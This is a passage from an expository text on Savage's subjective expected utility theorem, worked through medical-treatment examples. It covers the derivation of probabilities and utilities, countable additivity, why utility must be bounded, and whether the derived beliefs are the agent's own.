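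Snow concedes that this is milder than the usual Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss. The patient could also deny that her four preferences between single tickets commit her to a preference between the two sets of tickets. If the prize is full recovery, which nobody can win twice, there are no such sets to compare. The argument is therefore strongest when the prizes are small sums of money that a person can add up.

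### Why coin tosses help

Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg also showed that extra events, such as coin tosses, can rule out rankings like this one. Suppose the patient also considers two tosses of a fair coin, which split every state into four quarters, a, b, c and d, and that she finds the quarters of each state equally likely. Her comparison {4} ≺ {1, 3} must then hold within each quarter. If it failed in one, it would fail in all four, and adding the results would give {4} ⪰ {1, 3}.

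We now take the first comparison within quarter a, the second within b, the third within c and the fourth within d. The four events on the left no longer overlap, and neither do the four on the right, so we can add the comparisons and conclude that the union on the left must be less likely than the union on the right. But each union contains two quarters of states 1, 3 and 4 and one quarter of states 2 and 5, so the unions are equally likely. The patient therefore cannot extend her ranking to the coin tosses without violating one of the four properties.

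According to Snow, de Finetti knew that extra events could save his conjecture but did not use them. Snow doubts that coins belong in an account of purely personal belief, because they are gambling devices that bring in equally likely cases. Savage's P6 does not mention coins or objective chances, and the patient's own preferences determine which events are equally likely. But she must still be willing to compare her disease with many other events.

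### From fine partitions to numbers

Applied to bets, P6 implies that if E is more likely than F, the states can be divided into finitely many cells such that E is still more likely than the union of F and any one cell. When F is ∅, this implies that for every non-null event E, the states can be divided into finitely many cells, each less likely than E.

It follows that there are no *atoms*, which are non-null events whose parts are all either null or as likely as the whole. If A were an atom, we could divide the states into finitely many cells less likely than A. The part of A in each cell would be less likely than A, and therefore null. But a finite union of null events is null, so A would be null.

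Since there are no atoms, we can find non-null events as unlikely as we need. *Agreeing Probability Measures for Comparative Probability Structures* (Wakker 1981) uses this to build any number n of nearly equal cells. We take a very unlikely non-null event G, divide the states into finitely many pieces no more likely than G, and add each piece in turn to the cell that is least likely so far. At the end, no two cells differ by more than G. If G is unlikely enough, any r + 1 of the cells are together at least as likely as any r of them, which is Savage's definition of an *almost uniform* partition. When every set of states is an event, as Savage assumes, exactly equal cells exist too.

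An event's probability is the limit, as n grows, of the share of cells that it outranks. Suppose another patient wants to find her probability for type 1. Three coin tosses give eight sequences, which she finds equally likely. She prefers a bet on type 1 to a bet on five of the sequences, but prefers a bet on six of them to a bet on type 1. Her probability must then be between 5/8 and 6/8. More tosses narrow the range:

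| Tosses | Equal cells | Type 1 ranks above | Type 1 ranks below | Range for its probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 5 cells | 6 cells | 0.625 to 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | 10 cells | 11 cells | 0.625 to 0.6875 |
| 5 | 32 | 21 cells | 22 cells | 0.656 to 0.6875 |
| 6 | 64 | 42 cells | 43 cells | 0.656 to 0.672 |

Each toss splits every cell in two. Ranking above 5 of 8 cells is the same as ranking above 10 of 16, so the lower bound never falls, and similarly the upper bound never rises. The width of the range halves with each toss, so the bounds converge to a single number. The answers in the table fit a probability of 2/3, though further tosses could still lead to a slightly different number.

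The resulting numbers are additive. If E and F share no states, E outranks k of n equal cells, and F outranks m, then E ∪ F outranks k + m. By the same reasoning, E ∪ F cannot outrank more than k + m + 2. Dividing by n and letting n grow gives P(E ∪ F) = P(E) + P(F).

The numbers also preserve every strict comparison. Every non-null event has positive probability, because if we can divide the states into m cells that are all less likely than the event, its probability is at least 1/m. If E is more likely than F, then by P6, E is also more likely than the union of F and some non-null event disjoint from F, so P(E) exceeds P(F) by at least the probability of that event. P is the only measure that agrees with the ranking, because any such measure must give each of n equally likely cells probability 1/n and therefore lie within the same bounds.

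An example of Wakker's shows that equal cells alone are not enough for this last step. Suppose the state is the point between 0 and 1 where a pointer stops, and the events are finite unions of intervals. An agent ranks events by total length and breaks ties in favour of the event with more of its length in the left half. Her ranking is a qualitative probability. She can divide the states into any number of equally likely cells by pairing each interval in the left half with one of the same length in the right half. Given these cells, any probability measure that agreed with her ranking would have to make each event's probability equal to its length. But she finds the left half more likely than the right half, which has the same length, so no measure agrees with her ranking. P6 excludes these preferences, because adding any interval from the left half to the right half, however short, makes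 the right half the more likely event.

### Finite and countable additivity

Because P6 rules out atoms, it also requires infinitely many states. If there were only finitely many, at least one state would be non-null, and it would be an atom because it has no smaller parts.

The probabilities from Savage's proof are also only finitely additive. *Countable* additivity, the stronger textbook rule, also covers infinite sequences of events. Mackenzie (2019) says in *A foundation for probabilistic beliefs with or without atoms* that if there are as many states as real numbers, a countably additive measure without atoms on all sets of states would contradict the continuum hypothesis. Under that hypothesis, no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. The usual axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute it, so Abdellaoui and Wakker's claim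 that countable additivity is impossible because Savage counts every set of states as an event is a little too strong.

Without countable additivity, an agent can be indifferent between two acts even though one is better in every state. Let the states be the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, each with probability zero. Treatment f gives a patient 1/n extra years of life in state n, treatment g gives her none, and utility is the number of extra years. Treatment f is better in every state. But for any positive length of time, the probability that f gives at least that much is zero, so both treatments have expected utility zero. Mackenzie cites results that an agent needs countable additivity to avoid such violations of dominance and certain money pumps, which are series of trades that leave the agent worse off.

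Others resist the requirement, and *Finite Additivity, Complete Additivity, and the Comparative Principle* (Seidenfeld, Kadane and colleagues, 2023) discusses two of their concerns. The first is that in some settings only finitely additive probabilities exist. The second is that the reasons for countable additivity may also support a stronger rule, that any union of events with probability zero has probability zero, however many events there are. That rule would forbid an ordinary uniform distribution over the pointer's positions, since each single point has probability zero and together they have probability one. If the second concern is right, anyone who accepts that distribution needs a reason to require countable additivity but not the stronger rule.

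In 1964 the statistician Cesáreo Villegas identified *monotone continuity* as the condition the likelihood ranking must satisfy to give countable additivity. It applies to any sequence of events B₁, B₂ and so on, each of which contains the next. If every event in the sequence is at least as likely as an event A, then so is the event that all of them occur. The patient with numbered states violates this condition if she gives the even numbers probability 1/2. The events "1 or more", "2 or more" and so on all have probability one, so each is more likely than an even number. But no number belongs to all of them, so the event that they all occur is ∅, which is less likely than an even number.

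If a measure agrees with the ranking, it is countably additive exactly when monotone continuity holds. Villegas also proved that a qualitative probability with monotone continuity and no atoms has exactly one agreeing measure, and it is countably additive. For this result the events need only form a *σ-algebra*, a family that contains the complement of each of its members and the union of any sequence of them. This avoids the difficulty with Savage's family of all sets of states. The economist Kenneth Arrow added monotone continuity to Savage's framework in 1971 and thought it a "harmless simplification". Monotone continuity cannot replace the ban on atoms, because every ranking of finitely many states satisfies it, including the five-state counterexample.

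Mackenzie shows that the ban on atoms can be relaxed. Given monotone continuity, it is enough for some event without atoms to be at least as likely as its complement. A patient could then treat some possibilities as indivisible, provided that together they are no more likely than the rest.

### Fewer events and fewer states

Numerical probabilities can also be derived without P6, and some of the alternatives require comparisons among fewer events. Savage noted that his proof works for a σ-algebra. An *algebra* is less demanding, since it need only contain the unions of finitely many of its members. Wakker found that published proofs for algebras had wrongly relied on infinite unions, and he supplied a valid derivation of the probabilities. According to Abdellaoui and Wakker, it was not known whether Savage's whole theorem holds for algebras until Igor Kopylov proved in 2007 that it does.

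Kopylov's theorem also covers *mosaics*, families of events that may contain two events without containing their overlap. A patient might have a definite view of how likely she is to have type 1, and of how likely she is to carry a certain gene, but no view of how likely she is to have both. An algebra that contains the first two events must also contain the third. The ranking of events within a mosaic is still complete, so using a mosaic differs from allowing the ranking itself to be partial.

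Abdellaoui and Wakker instead replace P6 with the two weaker conditions described in the last section. Their proof starts with a small non-null event. Solvability lets them cut events exactly as likely as this one out of the remaining states, one after another. The other condition, which they call Archimedean, ensures that this ends after finitely many cuts, with n equally likely cells and a remainder less likely than any of them. Each cell's probability is then more than 1/(n + 1) and at most 1/n. If there are eight cells and type 1 ranks above five of them but below six, its probability is between 5/9 and 6/8. Starting with a less likely event tightens the bounds, as more coin tosses do in Savage's construction. The proof uses no infinite unions, so it works for any algebra of events.

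It also allows countable additivity without requiring it. The measure is countably additive if and only if a further condition holds, which Abdellaoui and Wakker call *set continuity*. Suppose the patient prefers some act to getting D for certain, and a sequence of events shrinks to ∅. Set continuity requires that, for at least one event in the sequence, she also prefers that act to a bet that gives her H if the event occurs and D otherwise.

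The gain for finite problems is small. If there are atoms, solvability requires the states to form n equally likely atoms, apart from null events. With a suitable n, this still allows any rational probability. For example, a patient who gives type 1 a probability of 60% can describe her problem with five equally likely states, three of which belong to type 1.

More seriously, a finite problem is then limited to two levels of outcome. Suppose the patient can get H, M or D, with M strictly between the other two. Getting M in one of the five states and D in the rest is better than D for certain but worse than getting H in that state and D in the rest. Solvability then requires that state to have a part such that getting H on that part and D elsewhere is as good as getting M on the whole state and D elsewhere, but a single state can't be divided. The patient can therefore derive probabilities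 from bets between H and D in a finite problem, but she again needs infinitely many states once she also considers standard care, which gives M.

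## How the proof gets a utility function over outcomes

Once the agent has numerical probabilities, every simple act *induces* a lottery, in which the probability of each outcome is the probability of the event where the act yields that outcome. If the patient's probability for type 1 is 0.6, surgery induces a lottery with a 60% chance of H and a 40% chance of D, and the drug induces one with a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of B.

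Every lottery also comes from some act. Because P is convex-ranged, we can divide the states into events with any probabilities that add up to one. For a lottery with chances of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 of H, M and D, we assign H to an event of probability 0.5, M to an event of probability 0.3 from the remaining states, and D to the rest. Savage can therefore apply von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem if the agent's preferences depend only on the lotteries and satisfy independence and continuity.

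### Why only the probabilities matter

Two acts that induce the same lottery may give their outcomes in different states. Savage proves that the agent is still indifferent between them, and we can break the proof into a series of swaps.

Suppose E and F are equally likely events that share no states. The agent is then indifferent between an act that gives x on E and y on F and a second act that gives y on E and x on F but otherwise agrees with the first. If she strictly prefers one of the outcomes, say x, we can change the outcome outside E and F to y in both acts, and by P2 her preference between them stays the same. The acts are now bets on E and on F with the same prizes, so she is indifferent between them. If she is instead indifferent between x and y, then by P3 she is indifferent between them given E and given F, so she is again indifferent between the acts.

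A few swaps can turn one act into another with the same lottery. Here the four events are equally likely:

| Act | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 | Event 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | M | D | H | M |
| After swapping events 1 and 3 | H | D | M | M |
| After also swapping events 2 and 4 | H | M | M | D |

If the events don't have equal probabilities, we can cut them into pieces that do, again because P is convex-ranged. Simple acts have finitely many outcomes, so finitely many swaps are enough.

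Economists call this property *probabilistic sophistication*. It fails for the earlier patient who violated P4, because she cares which type goes with M.

### From the sure-thing principle to independence

Suppose the patient prefers lottery p to lottery q. Independence requires that she also prefer an even mixture of p and r to an even mixture of q and r. We take acts f, g and h that induce p, q and r respectively, and whose outcomes are unrelated to the toss of a fair coin. The act "f if heads, h if tails" then induces the first mixture, and "g if heads, h if tails" induces the second. Both acts give h on tails, so by P2 she prefers the first act if and only if she prefers f to g given heads.

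It remains to show that she prefers f to g given heads. Exchanging heads and tails leaves every lottery unchanged, so her preference between f and g must be the same given heads as given tails. If g were at least as good as f given heads, it would also be at least as good given tails, and therefore at least as good overall, which contradicts her preference for f over g.

Replacing the coin with n equally likely events extends the same reasoning to any mixture with rational proportions. P6 extends it to irrational proportions, because a strict preference given an event still holds after a small enough change in the event's probability. Savage doesn't need an actual coin, because he can combine the same share of every event on which f and g are both constant. Within the combined event, f and g each have the same chance of each outcome as they have overall.

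Continuity also comes from P6. Suppose p ≻ q ≻ r, let f and g be acts that induce p and q, and let w be the worst outcome that p or r could give. By P6, we can change f's outcome to w on an event of positive probability and still have an act better than g. We do this once for each outcome of f, then shrink the changed events until they take up the same share of each outcome's probability. The new act induces a mixture of p and a small chance of w that is better than q. Replacing w with r can't make the mixture worse, so some mixture of p and r is better than q. A similar argument gives a mixture that is worse than q. Savage states P6 for acts in general because this step needs it, although the derivation of probabilities uses it only for bets.

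### Measuring a patient's utilities

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem now supplies a utility function u. For example, we can measure the utilities of another patient, who also gives type 1 a probability of 0.6. We set u(D) = 0 and u(H) = 1.

A bet that gives H if some event occurs and D otherwise gets better as the event becomes more probable. Savage proves that for any outcome ranked between D and H, exactly one probability makes the bet as good as the outcome. The bet is better than the outcome above that probability and worse below it. Neither can be strictly better at that probability, because by continuity a strict preference would persist if the probability changed slightly.

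Suppose the threshold for A is 0.8 and the threshold for B is 0.9. Then u(A) = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, and similarly u(B) = 0.9. By independence, we can replace A and B in the drug's lottery with equally good bets on H. This leaves a single bet in which H has probability 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.84, which is also the drug's expected utility. Any act whose outcomes lie between D and H reduces to a bet on H in the same way, and the patient prefers the act whose bet gives H the higher probability, so she maximises expected utility.

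Outcomes outside this range need one more step. Suppose an outcome W is worse for her than death, and she is indifferent between D for certain and a lottery with a 20% chance of H and an 80% chance of W. Then 0 = 0.2 + 0.8u(W), so u(W) = −0.25.

We can use these utilities to predict choices that the patient has not yet made. A 50% chance of A, with D otherwise, has expected utility 0.4, and a 45% chance of H, with D otherwise, has expected utility 0.45, so she should prefer the chance of H. If she prefers the chance of A, then 0.5u(A) must exceed 0.45, so u(A) must be above 0.9. But her first choice implied that u(A) is 0.8. No utility function fits both preferences, so if we have her probabilities right, she violates at least one of P1 to P6.

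Abdellaoui and Wakker consider the route through lotteries roundabout and derive expected utility for simple acts directly. They point out that Savage needs events of every probability because he applies a theorem about all lotteries. In one of their examples, the states are the rational numbers from 0 up to but not including 1, the events are finite unions of intervals with rational endpoints, and an event's probability is its total length. No event has an irrational probability such as 1/√2, so no act yields a lottery with such a probability. An agent in this example can still maximise expected utility, and Abdellaoui and Wakker's theorem covers her preferences although Savage's does not.

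### What the numbers mean

We chose the zero and the unit of the utility scale, so u(A) = 0.8 doesn't mean that A is 80% as good as full recovery. If we multiply every utility by 100 and add 20, D, A and H have utilities of 20, 100 and 120. These numbers represent the same preferences, but A now has 83% of the utility of H.

Ratios of utility *differences* do have a meaning. On the first scale, the step from A to H is 0.2 and the step from D to A is 0.8. On the second, they are 20 and 80. On both scales the first step is a quarter of the second, which means the patient will give up A for a gamble between H and D only if the odds of H are at least four to one.

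We can't tell from these odds why she is so cautious. Suppose she assigns utilities of 0, 0.7 and 1 to having 0, 10 and 20 more years of healthy life. She would refuse to trade a certain 10 years for a 60% chance of 20 years and a 40% chance of none. Perhaps the first decade matters much more to her than the second, since it would let her see her children grow up. Or perhaps both decades matter equally and she dislikes gambling with her life. The same utilities fit both explanations, so we cannot tell from her preferences among acts which is right.

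We can even compare utility differences without using numerical probabilities, by a method that appears in Wakker (1993), in *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models*. Suppose treatment f gives the patient 5 years if she has type 2, and treatment g gives her 12. We vary what they give for type 1:

| Years if type 1 under f | Years if type 1 under g | Her preference |
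|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | f |
| 20 | 10 | g |

Having 10 years rather than none makes up for the loss if she has type 2, but having 20 years rather than 10 does not, so the first step must be larger in utility. This still doesn't isolate the strength of her desires, because she made both choices without knowing her type, and a fear of ending up with no years could explain them. To separate the two explanations, we would need other evidence, such as her own judgement of how much each decade matters.

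### Acts with infinitely many outcomes

The proof so far covers only simple acts. Savage concedes that these might seem to be enough in practice. For example, we could round lifespans to the nearest microsecond and ignore any over a thousand years, which leaves finitely many. But he thinks that infinite sets often make a problem simpler. Geometry, for instance, would be very hard to study if space contained only finitely many points.

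Under P1 to P6, preferences among simple acts do not determine preferences among acts with infinitely many outcomes. The earlier patient who scored treatments by months of survival satisfies all six, as does someone who only wants to minimise the probability of surviving just one month. They agree about simple treatments, because the limit in the patient's score is zero for those. But the patient prefers one of the two treatments in the example to the other, while the other person is indifferent because that probability is zero for both. P7 excludes the patient's preferences but not the other person's.

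P7 also fixes the value of many acts with infinitely many outcomes. Suppose all of an act's outcomes have utilities between 0, the utility of D, and 1, the utility of H. We sort the states into ten events, according to whether the outcome's utility is between 0 and 0.1, between 0.1 and 0.2, and so on. On each event, we replace the act with a lottery between H and D whose utility is at the top of the band. This lottery is at least as good as every outcome it replaces, so by P7 the change doesn't make the act worse. Similarly, using lotteries at the bottom of each band doesn't make the act better. The original act therefore ranks between two simple acts whose expected utilities differ by 0.1, and its expected utility also lies between theirs. We can make this gap as small as we like by using more bands, so the act's value must equal its expected utility.

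### Why utility must be bounded

This argument works only if the act's utilities lie between two fixed numbers. Savage's axioms imply that utility is always bounded in this way. Savage first thought that the axioms left this open, but he and Fishburn later discovered that they did not, and Fishburn published a proof in 1970.

Suppose utility had no upper limit. We could then choose outcomes x₁, x₂, x₃, …, each better than the one before, such that xₙ has a utility of at least 2ⁿ. We could also choose disjoint events E₁, E₂, E₃, … such that Eₙ has probability 1/2ⁿ. Let treatment f give xₙ on each Eₙ, and x₁ on any states left over, which together have probability zero. This is Bernoulli's gamble, usually called the St Petersburg game, with prizes measured in utility.

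Treatment f is better than every outcome. To see this, let a simplified treatment agree with f on the first N events and give x₁ everywhere else. By P7, f is at least as good as the simplified treatment. Each of the first N events contributes at least 1 to the simplified treatment's expected utility, so that expected utility is at least N. For any outcome y, we can choose N larger than u(y), so f is better than y.

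Now let treatment g give x₂ on E₁ and otherwise agree with f. E₁ has probability 1/2 and x₂ is better than x₁, so by P3 g is better than f. But f is better than every outcome of g, so by P7 f is at least as good as g. This is a contradiction, so utility must have an upper limit. A mirror-image argument shows that it also has a lower limit.

Being bounded is a stronger requirement than being finite. P1 to P6 already rule out any single outcome with infinite utility. Savage considers the idea that death is infinitely bad and replies that this is not true of anyone who would cross the street to greet a friend. But a patient could assign finite utility to every lifespan and still have unbounded utility, if utility grew without limit as lifespan increased.

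Boundedness also limits which gambles the patient will accept. Suppose no outcome has a utility above 10, on the scale where D is 0 and H is 1. Then the patient would refuse to give up a certain full recovery for a 9% chance of any outcome, however wonderful, and a 91% chance of death.

Savage doubted that any act had infinite utility, apart from "theological questions". He still declined to make boundedness an axiom, because statisticians often use unbounded utilities for convenience. For example, they may let the penalty for an estimate grow with the square of its error. He thought this harmless when huge errors are very improbable, but if boundedness were an axiom, every such example would contradict the theory. His postulates were later found to imply boundedness anyway, so all these examples do contradict it.

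### Admitting unbounded utility

Wakker says people had mainly blamed P6 and P7 for this result. He instead blames the requirement in P1 that the agent rank *all* acts, including St Petersburg acts. He knows of no sensible way to rank every act when utility is unbounded. He agrees with the economists Robert Aumann and David Schmeidler that completeness over many options is "the most questionable condition in decision theory".

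His version of Savage's theorem therefore applies to a smaller set of acts. The set must contain all simple acts, and for every other act in it, some of its *truncations*, which cap the act's best outcomes or put a floor under its worst. Preferences within the set are still complete. Wakker keeps P4 and P5, requires P2 and P6 only for simple acts, similarly restricts P3, and replaces P7 with a related dominance condition. He also adds two conditions:

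- Every act in the set is exactly as good as some simple act.
- If an act is better than some simple act, it remains better when we cap its best outcomes at a high enough level. Likewise, if it is worse, it remains worse when we put a low enough floor under its worst outcomes. Wakker calls this *truncation-continuity*.

The St Petersburg treatment cannot belong to such a set. If it did, it would be exactly as good as some simple act, which has a finite expected utility. But capping the treatment at a high enough level gives another simple act with a higher expected utility. The uncapped treatment is at least as good as the capped one, so it would also have to be better than the first simple act, which is a contradiction.

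Wakker's theorem can allow other acts with unbounded outcomes. Suppose xₙ has a utility of exactly 2ⁿ, and a treatment gives xₙ with probability 3/4ⁿ. Its expected utility is 3/2 + 3/4 + 3/8 + … = 3. The theorem also allows normally distributed utilities, which Savage's excludes.

Toulet's *An Axiomatic Model of Unbounded Utility Functions* (1986) had already relaxed completeness for the same purpose. Wakker thinks her model leaves several problems open, including how to handle utility that is unbounded both above and below.

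*Utility need not be bounded*, an online essay that also proposes restricting the acts, compares the problem to integration. The sine function has no integral over the whole real line, and we accept this without concluding that the real numbers must be bounded. The essay argues that we should likewise accept that some acts have no utility. A reader objects that people can give some credence to being offered a St Petersburg game and have preferences about whether to take it. A theory that excludes the game gives them no guidance, whereas a bounded utility function assigns it a finite value.

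A patient can consistently have either bounded or unbounded utility. If her utility is bounded, she can rank every act but must accept that, beyond some point, further improvements add almost nothing. Unbounded utility avoids that limit, but she then has to leave some acts unranked. Savage's axioms support bounded utility only because P1 requires a complete ranking of every function from states to outcomes, so they provide no independent reason for a patient who leaves some acts unranked to think that her utilities should be bounded.

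## Whether the derived utilities and probabilities are the agent's own

If a patient's preferences satisfy Savage's axioms, she ranks treatments *as if* she were maximising expected utility with the derived probabilities and utilities. The theorem doesn't establish that those probabilities are her degrees of belief, or that those utilities measure how much she values each outcome, because other probabilities and utilities can produce the same preferences.

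### One set of preferences, two sets of beliefs

Suppose a patient's preferences fit a probability of 1/2 for each type and a utility function u with values of 1, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0 for H, B, A, M and D. They would fit equally well with a different description. She could think type 1 is twice as probable as type 2, but expect type 1 to dull her enjoyment of life, so that every outcome is worth half as much to her with type 1 as with type 2. Her probabilities are then 2/3 and 1/3, and her utilities are 0.75u for type 1 and 1.5u for type 2.

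| Treatment | First description | Second description |
|---|---|---|
| Surgery (H, D) | 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0 = 0.5 | 2/3 × 0.75 + 1/3 × 0 = 0.5 |
| Drug (A, B) | 1/2 × 0.8 + 1/2 × 0.9 = 0.85 | 2/3 × 0.6 + 1/3 × 1.35 = 0.85 |
| Standard care (M, M) | 1/2 × 0.7 + 1/2 × 0.7 = 0.7 | 2/3 × 0.525 + 1/3 × 1.05 = 0.7 |

The two descriptions agree about every other act too, because only the product of probability and utility in each state affects an act's expected utility, and 2/3 × 0.75u and 1/3 × 1.5u both equal 1/2 × u. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, gives a general recipe that he credits to the economist Edi Karni. We multiply each state's probability by any positive number, divide the utilities in that state by the same number, and rescale the probabilities so that they add up to one. This lets us give type 1 any probability strictly between 0 and 1. Savage's probability measure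 is unique only among descriptions that give each outcome the same utility in every state.

P3 and P4 don't exclude the second description, because they don't fix the scale of utility in each state. Multiplying all the utilities for one type by a positive number leaves the order of the outcomes unchanged, so P3 still holds. P4 also holds, because all the gaps between outcomes change by the same factor, unlike for the earlier patient, who valued M differently, relative to H and D, for the two types. To tell the two descriptions apart, we would need to know how the patient compares recovering from type 1 with recovering from type 2, but her choices among treatments can't show this because no treatment lets her choose her type.

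Watching her respond to evidence wouldn't distinguish the two descriptions either. Suppose a test result is four times as probable for type 1 as for type 2. Her probability for type 1 rises to 4/5 in the first description and to 8/9 in the second. In the second, the products of probability and scale are then 8/9 × 0.75 = 2/3 for type 1 and 1/9 × 1.5 = 1/6 for type 2. Their ratio is four to one, as in the first, so both descriptions predict the same choices after the test.

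*The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* (Nau 2006) concludes that assigning state-independent utilities is "ultimately arbitrary and untestable", even for an agent who satisfies the state-independence axiom. This arbitrariness matters if we want to know what the patient believes, but not if we only want to predict which treatments she will choose.

### The letters between Aumann and Savage

According to *A parsimonious theory of evidence-based choice* (2016), the economist Jacques Drèze spelled out the difficulty in 1961. Robert Aumann raised it in a letter to Savage dated 8 January 1971 (Aumann 1987), which Drèze published in a book of essays. Aumann's example is a man whose wife may die, and who may care much less about money without her.

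Baccelli develops the example. Mrs Smith needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her. Her husband is a surgeon, and she wants to know how likely he thinks she is to survive. A decision theorist tries to find out by letting him bet sums of up to $100 on the result. If she survives, x dollars have a utility of x for him. What the bets reveal depends on the utility of money to him if she dies:

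| Utility of x dollars if she dies | His probability that she dies | What Savage's method finds |
|---|---|---|
| √x | 1/2 | No consistent ranking of events |
| −x | 1/3 | Her death is less likely than an impossible event |
| The same for every x | 1/2 | Her death has probability 0 |
| x/2 | 1/2 | Her death has probability 1/3 |

The first two husbands violate Savage's axioms, so the theorist at least has a warning. The first would become more cautious about money if his wife died, which violates P4. The second would renounce worldly goods, which violates P3. Baccelli says that the second husband violates no other axiom, but P3 follows from the rest, so this husband must violate another. He violates P7, because he would rather have $100 for certain than nothing for certain, yet would rather receive the $100 only if she survives than receive it for certain.

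The other two husbands satisfy all seven axioms. Nothing would matter to the third after his wife's death, so her death counts as a null event and gets probability zero, although he thinks it as likely as not. The fourth would enjoy everything half as much if she died. When he bets, he therefore gives her survival twice the weight of her death, and Savage's method attributes the whole difference to his beliefs. In both cases Mrs Smith would become too optimistic about her survival, even though the theorist would correctly predict every bet.

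Savage replied that the outcomes needed a fuller description. "$50 with his wife alive" and "$50 after her death" are different outcomes, and the theory allows them to have different utilities. He knew that this led to strange language, such as his own statement that he wouldn't mind being hanged if it did no damage to his health or reputation. He thought such talk worth tolerating because it let the theory cover the danger of hanging.

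The same scaling is still mathematically possible after this change, but if the description of an outcome includes everything Mr Smith cares about, he has no reason to value it differently in different states. However, he must then rank impossible acts, such as one that gives him "$50 with his wife alive" even if the operation kills her. Baccelli also objects that Savage's approach rules out state-dependent utility by definition, although insurance economists routinely assume that the value of money depends on health.

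The derived probabilities can depend on which outcomes we treat as the same in different states. In 1990 the statisticians Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane and the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld showed this with two currencies. In a simplified version of their example, a dollar is worth 100 yen in state 1 and 150 yen in state 2. For small stakes, an agent is indifferent between winning a dollar in state 1 and winning a dollar in state 2. If we treat a dollar as the same outcome in both states, we conclude that she finds the states equally probable. But 300 yen are worth $3 in state 1 and only $2 in state 2, so she prefers to win 300 yen in state 1. If we treat a yen as the same outcome in both states, we conclude that she gives state 1 a probability of 3/5. Her preferences satisfy the axioms in either currency and don't determine which one we should use.

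### Looking for evidence beyond bets

One response is to stop separating belief from value and assign a single number to each outcome in each state, which stands for the product of the state's probability and the outcome's utility. We can then predict choices from these numbers. Baccelli accepts that this is enough for much of economics, but it does not give Mrs Smith an answer.

Drèze instead studied people who can influence which state occurs. Their efforts to bring about one state rather than another provide information that bets don't. If Mr Smith could pay for a better surgeon, for example, we could learn something about how he compares life with his wife to life without her from how much he was willing to pay. But influence also makes bets harder to interpret. In Drèze's example, an archer who is offered a prize for missing the target may miss on purpose, so accepting the bet doesn't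 show that he doubts his skill. Karni later developed a version of this approach that explicitly describes the actions by which people influence events. Baccelli's main objection is that many people whose beliefs interest us have no such influence. Mr Smith can't affect his wife's operation, and an expert on the economy usually can't affect it.

Karni and David Schmeidler found a method that works without influence. It uses preferences over *hypothetical lotteries*, whose prizes specify a state as well as an outcome and whose probabilities are given. The patient sets aside her beliefs about her type and says, for example, whether she would rather have type 1 and recover, or have type 2 and let a fair coin toss decide whether she recovers or dies. Suppose she is indifferent, and finds dying of either type equally bad. If death has utility 0, recovery from type 1 is worth half as much to her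 as recovery from type 2.

Together with her actual choices, this answer determines her probabilities. In the first table, a bet on type 1 with H as the prize and D as the alternative was exactly as good as the same bet on type 2, so the product of probability and utility is the same for both types. Since recovery is worth half as much to her with type 1, type 1 must be twice as probable. Her probabilities are therefore 2/3 and 1/3, and the second description was right. The method requires her hypothetical preferences to agree with her actual ones for each type. If an agent is indifferent between all outcomes in some state even when considering hypothetical lotteries, as the third husband may be, the method doesn't determine the probability of that state.

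Karni and Schmeidler's method relies on preferences that nobody could express by choosing. The patient, for example, can't choose between certainly having type 1 and certainly having type 2. Baccelli argues that any complete solution must go beyond choice in this way. His argument seems conclusive for cases like the patient's, because the two descriptions imply the same choices among all the options available to her. But once we accept her answers about hypothetical lotteries as evidence, it is hard to see why we shouldn't also ask her how probable she thinks type 1 is. The method does stay closer to the beliefs she acts on than asking her directly would, because half of its data are real choices.

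### Acts that nobody could perform

Savage's theorem relies on impossible acts even when the state isn't included in the outcome. It requires a constant act for every outcome, meaning an act that gives that outcome in every state. The patient must therefore rank an act that gives full recovery even if the disease is fatal, and Savage's cook must rank one that gives a six-egg omelette even if the sixth egg is rotten.

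Gaifman and Liu (2018), in *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*, accept that the cook can imagine such a miracle, but object that he must also take it seriously enough to rank it alongside his real options. They distinguish this from the ordinary idealisation that gives Savage's agent unlimited powers of logic and calculation, because those powers wouldn't help anyone decide how much to value an impossibility. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, makes a similar objection using an act that lets a coin toss determine whether there is a nuclear attack.

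The philosopher John Broome discussed the problem in 1991 as the "rectangular field assumption", which requires that the agent be able to combine any outcome with any state. The assumption is hardest to defend when outcomes include everything that matters. For example, if an outcome includes relief at having escaped type 2, no act could give it to a patient who has type 2. In 1999 James Joyce objected that a rational person needn't have preferences about acts she knows to be impossible. He suggested requiring only that it be *possible* to extend her actual preferences to a larger set that satisfies the axioms. She then doesn't have to rank impossible acts, but her probabilities are usually no longer unique, since different extensions may yield different ones.

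Both philosophers favoured Richard Jeffrey's approach, in which people rank propositions they consider possible and no constant acts are needed. However, preferences in Jeffrey's theory determine a unique probability measure only if utility is unbounded above and below. His theory therefore makes beliefs harder to identify in one respect.

In *Context-dependent Utilities*, Gaifman and Liu keep Savage's framework but assume only two constant acts, one better than the other. This weaker assumption is enough for the whole derivation of probabilities, which needs only bets between two outcomes. It also gives a utility to every outcome that some act yields on a non-null event, and preferences among simple acts then follow expected utility. It is an open question whether a modified P7 could extend the result to acts with infinitely many outcomes. Gaifman and Liu regard the scenarios their approach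 excludes as theoretical ones that a model of human decisions doesn't need.

An outcome can have a utility even if it has no constant act. Suppose M is possible only for type 1, while H and D are possible for both types. We can still measure M against bets between H and D, as before, by making the comparison given type 1. But for M to have the same utility throughout type 1, P3 must also cover outcomes that have no constant act.

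A patient may still find it hard to name two suitable outcomes. Full recovery is impossible in a state where her disease is incurable. Winning or not winning $100 is possible in every state, but $100 may be worth less to her in some states than in others, as it was to Mr Smith. Describing outcomes in terms of everything she cares about makes their utilities vary less from state to state but makes the constant acts less plausible, while a sparse description has the opposite effect.

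### Small worlds

Savage called the simplified problems that people isolate in practice *small worlds*, and the fully detailed one the *grand world*. An outcome in a small world usually leaves some uncertainty, so its utility is an average over what might follow. This average can differ between states, and preferences in the small world may then yield the wrong probabilities even though they satisfy every axiom.

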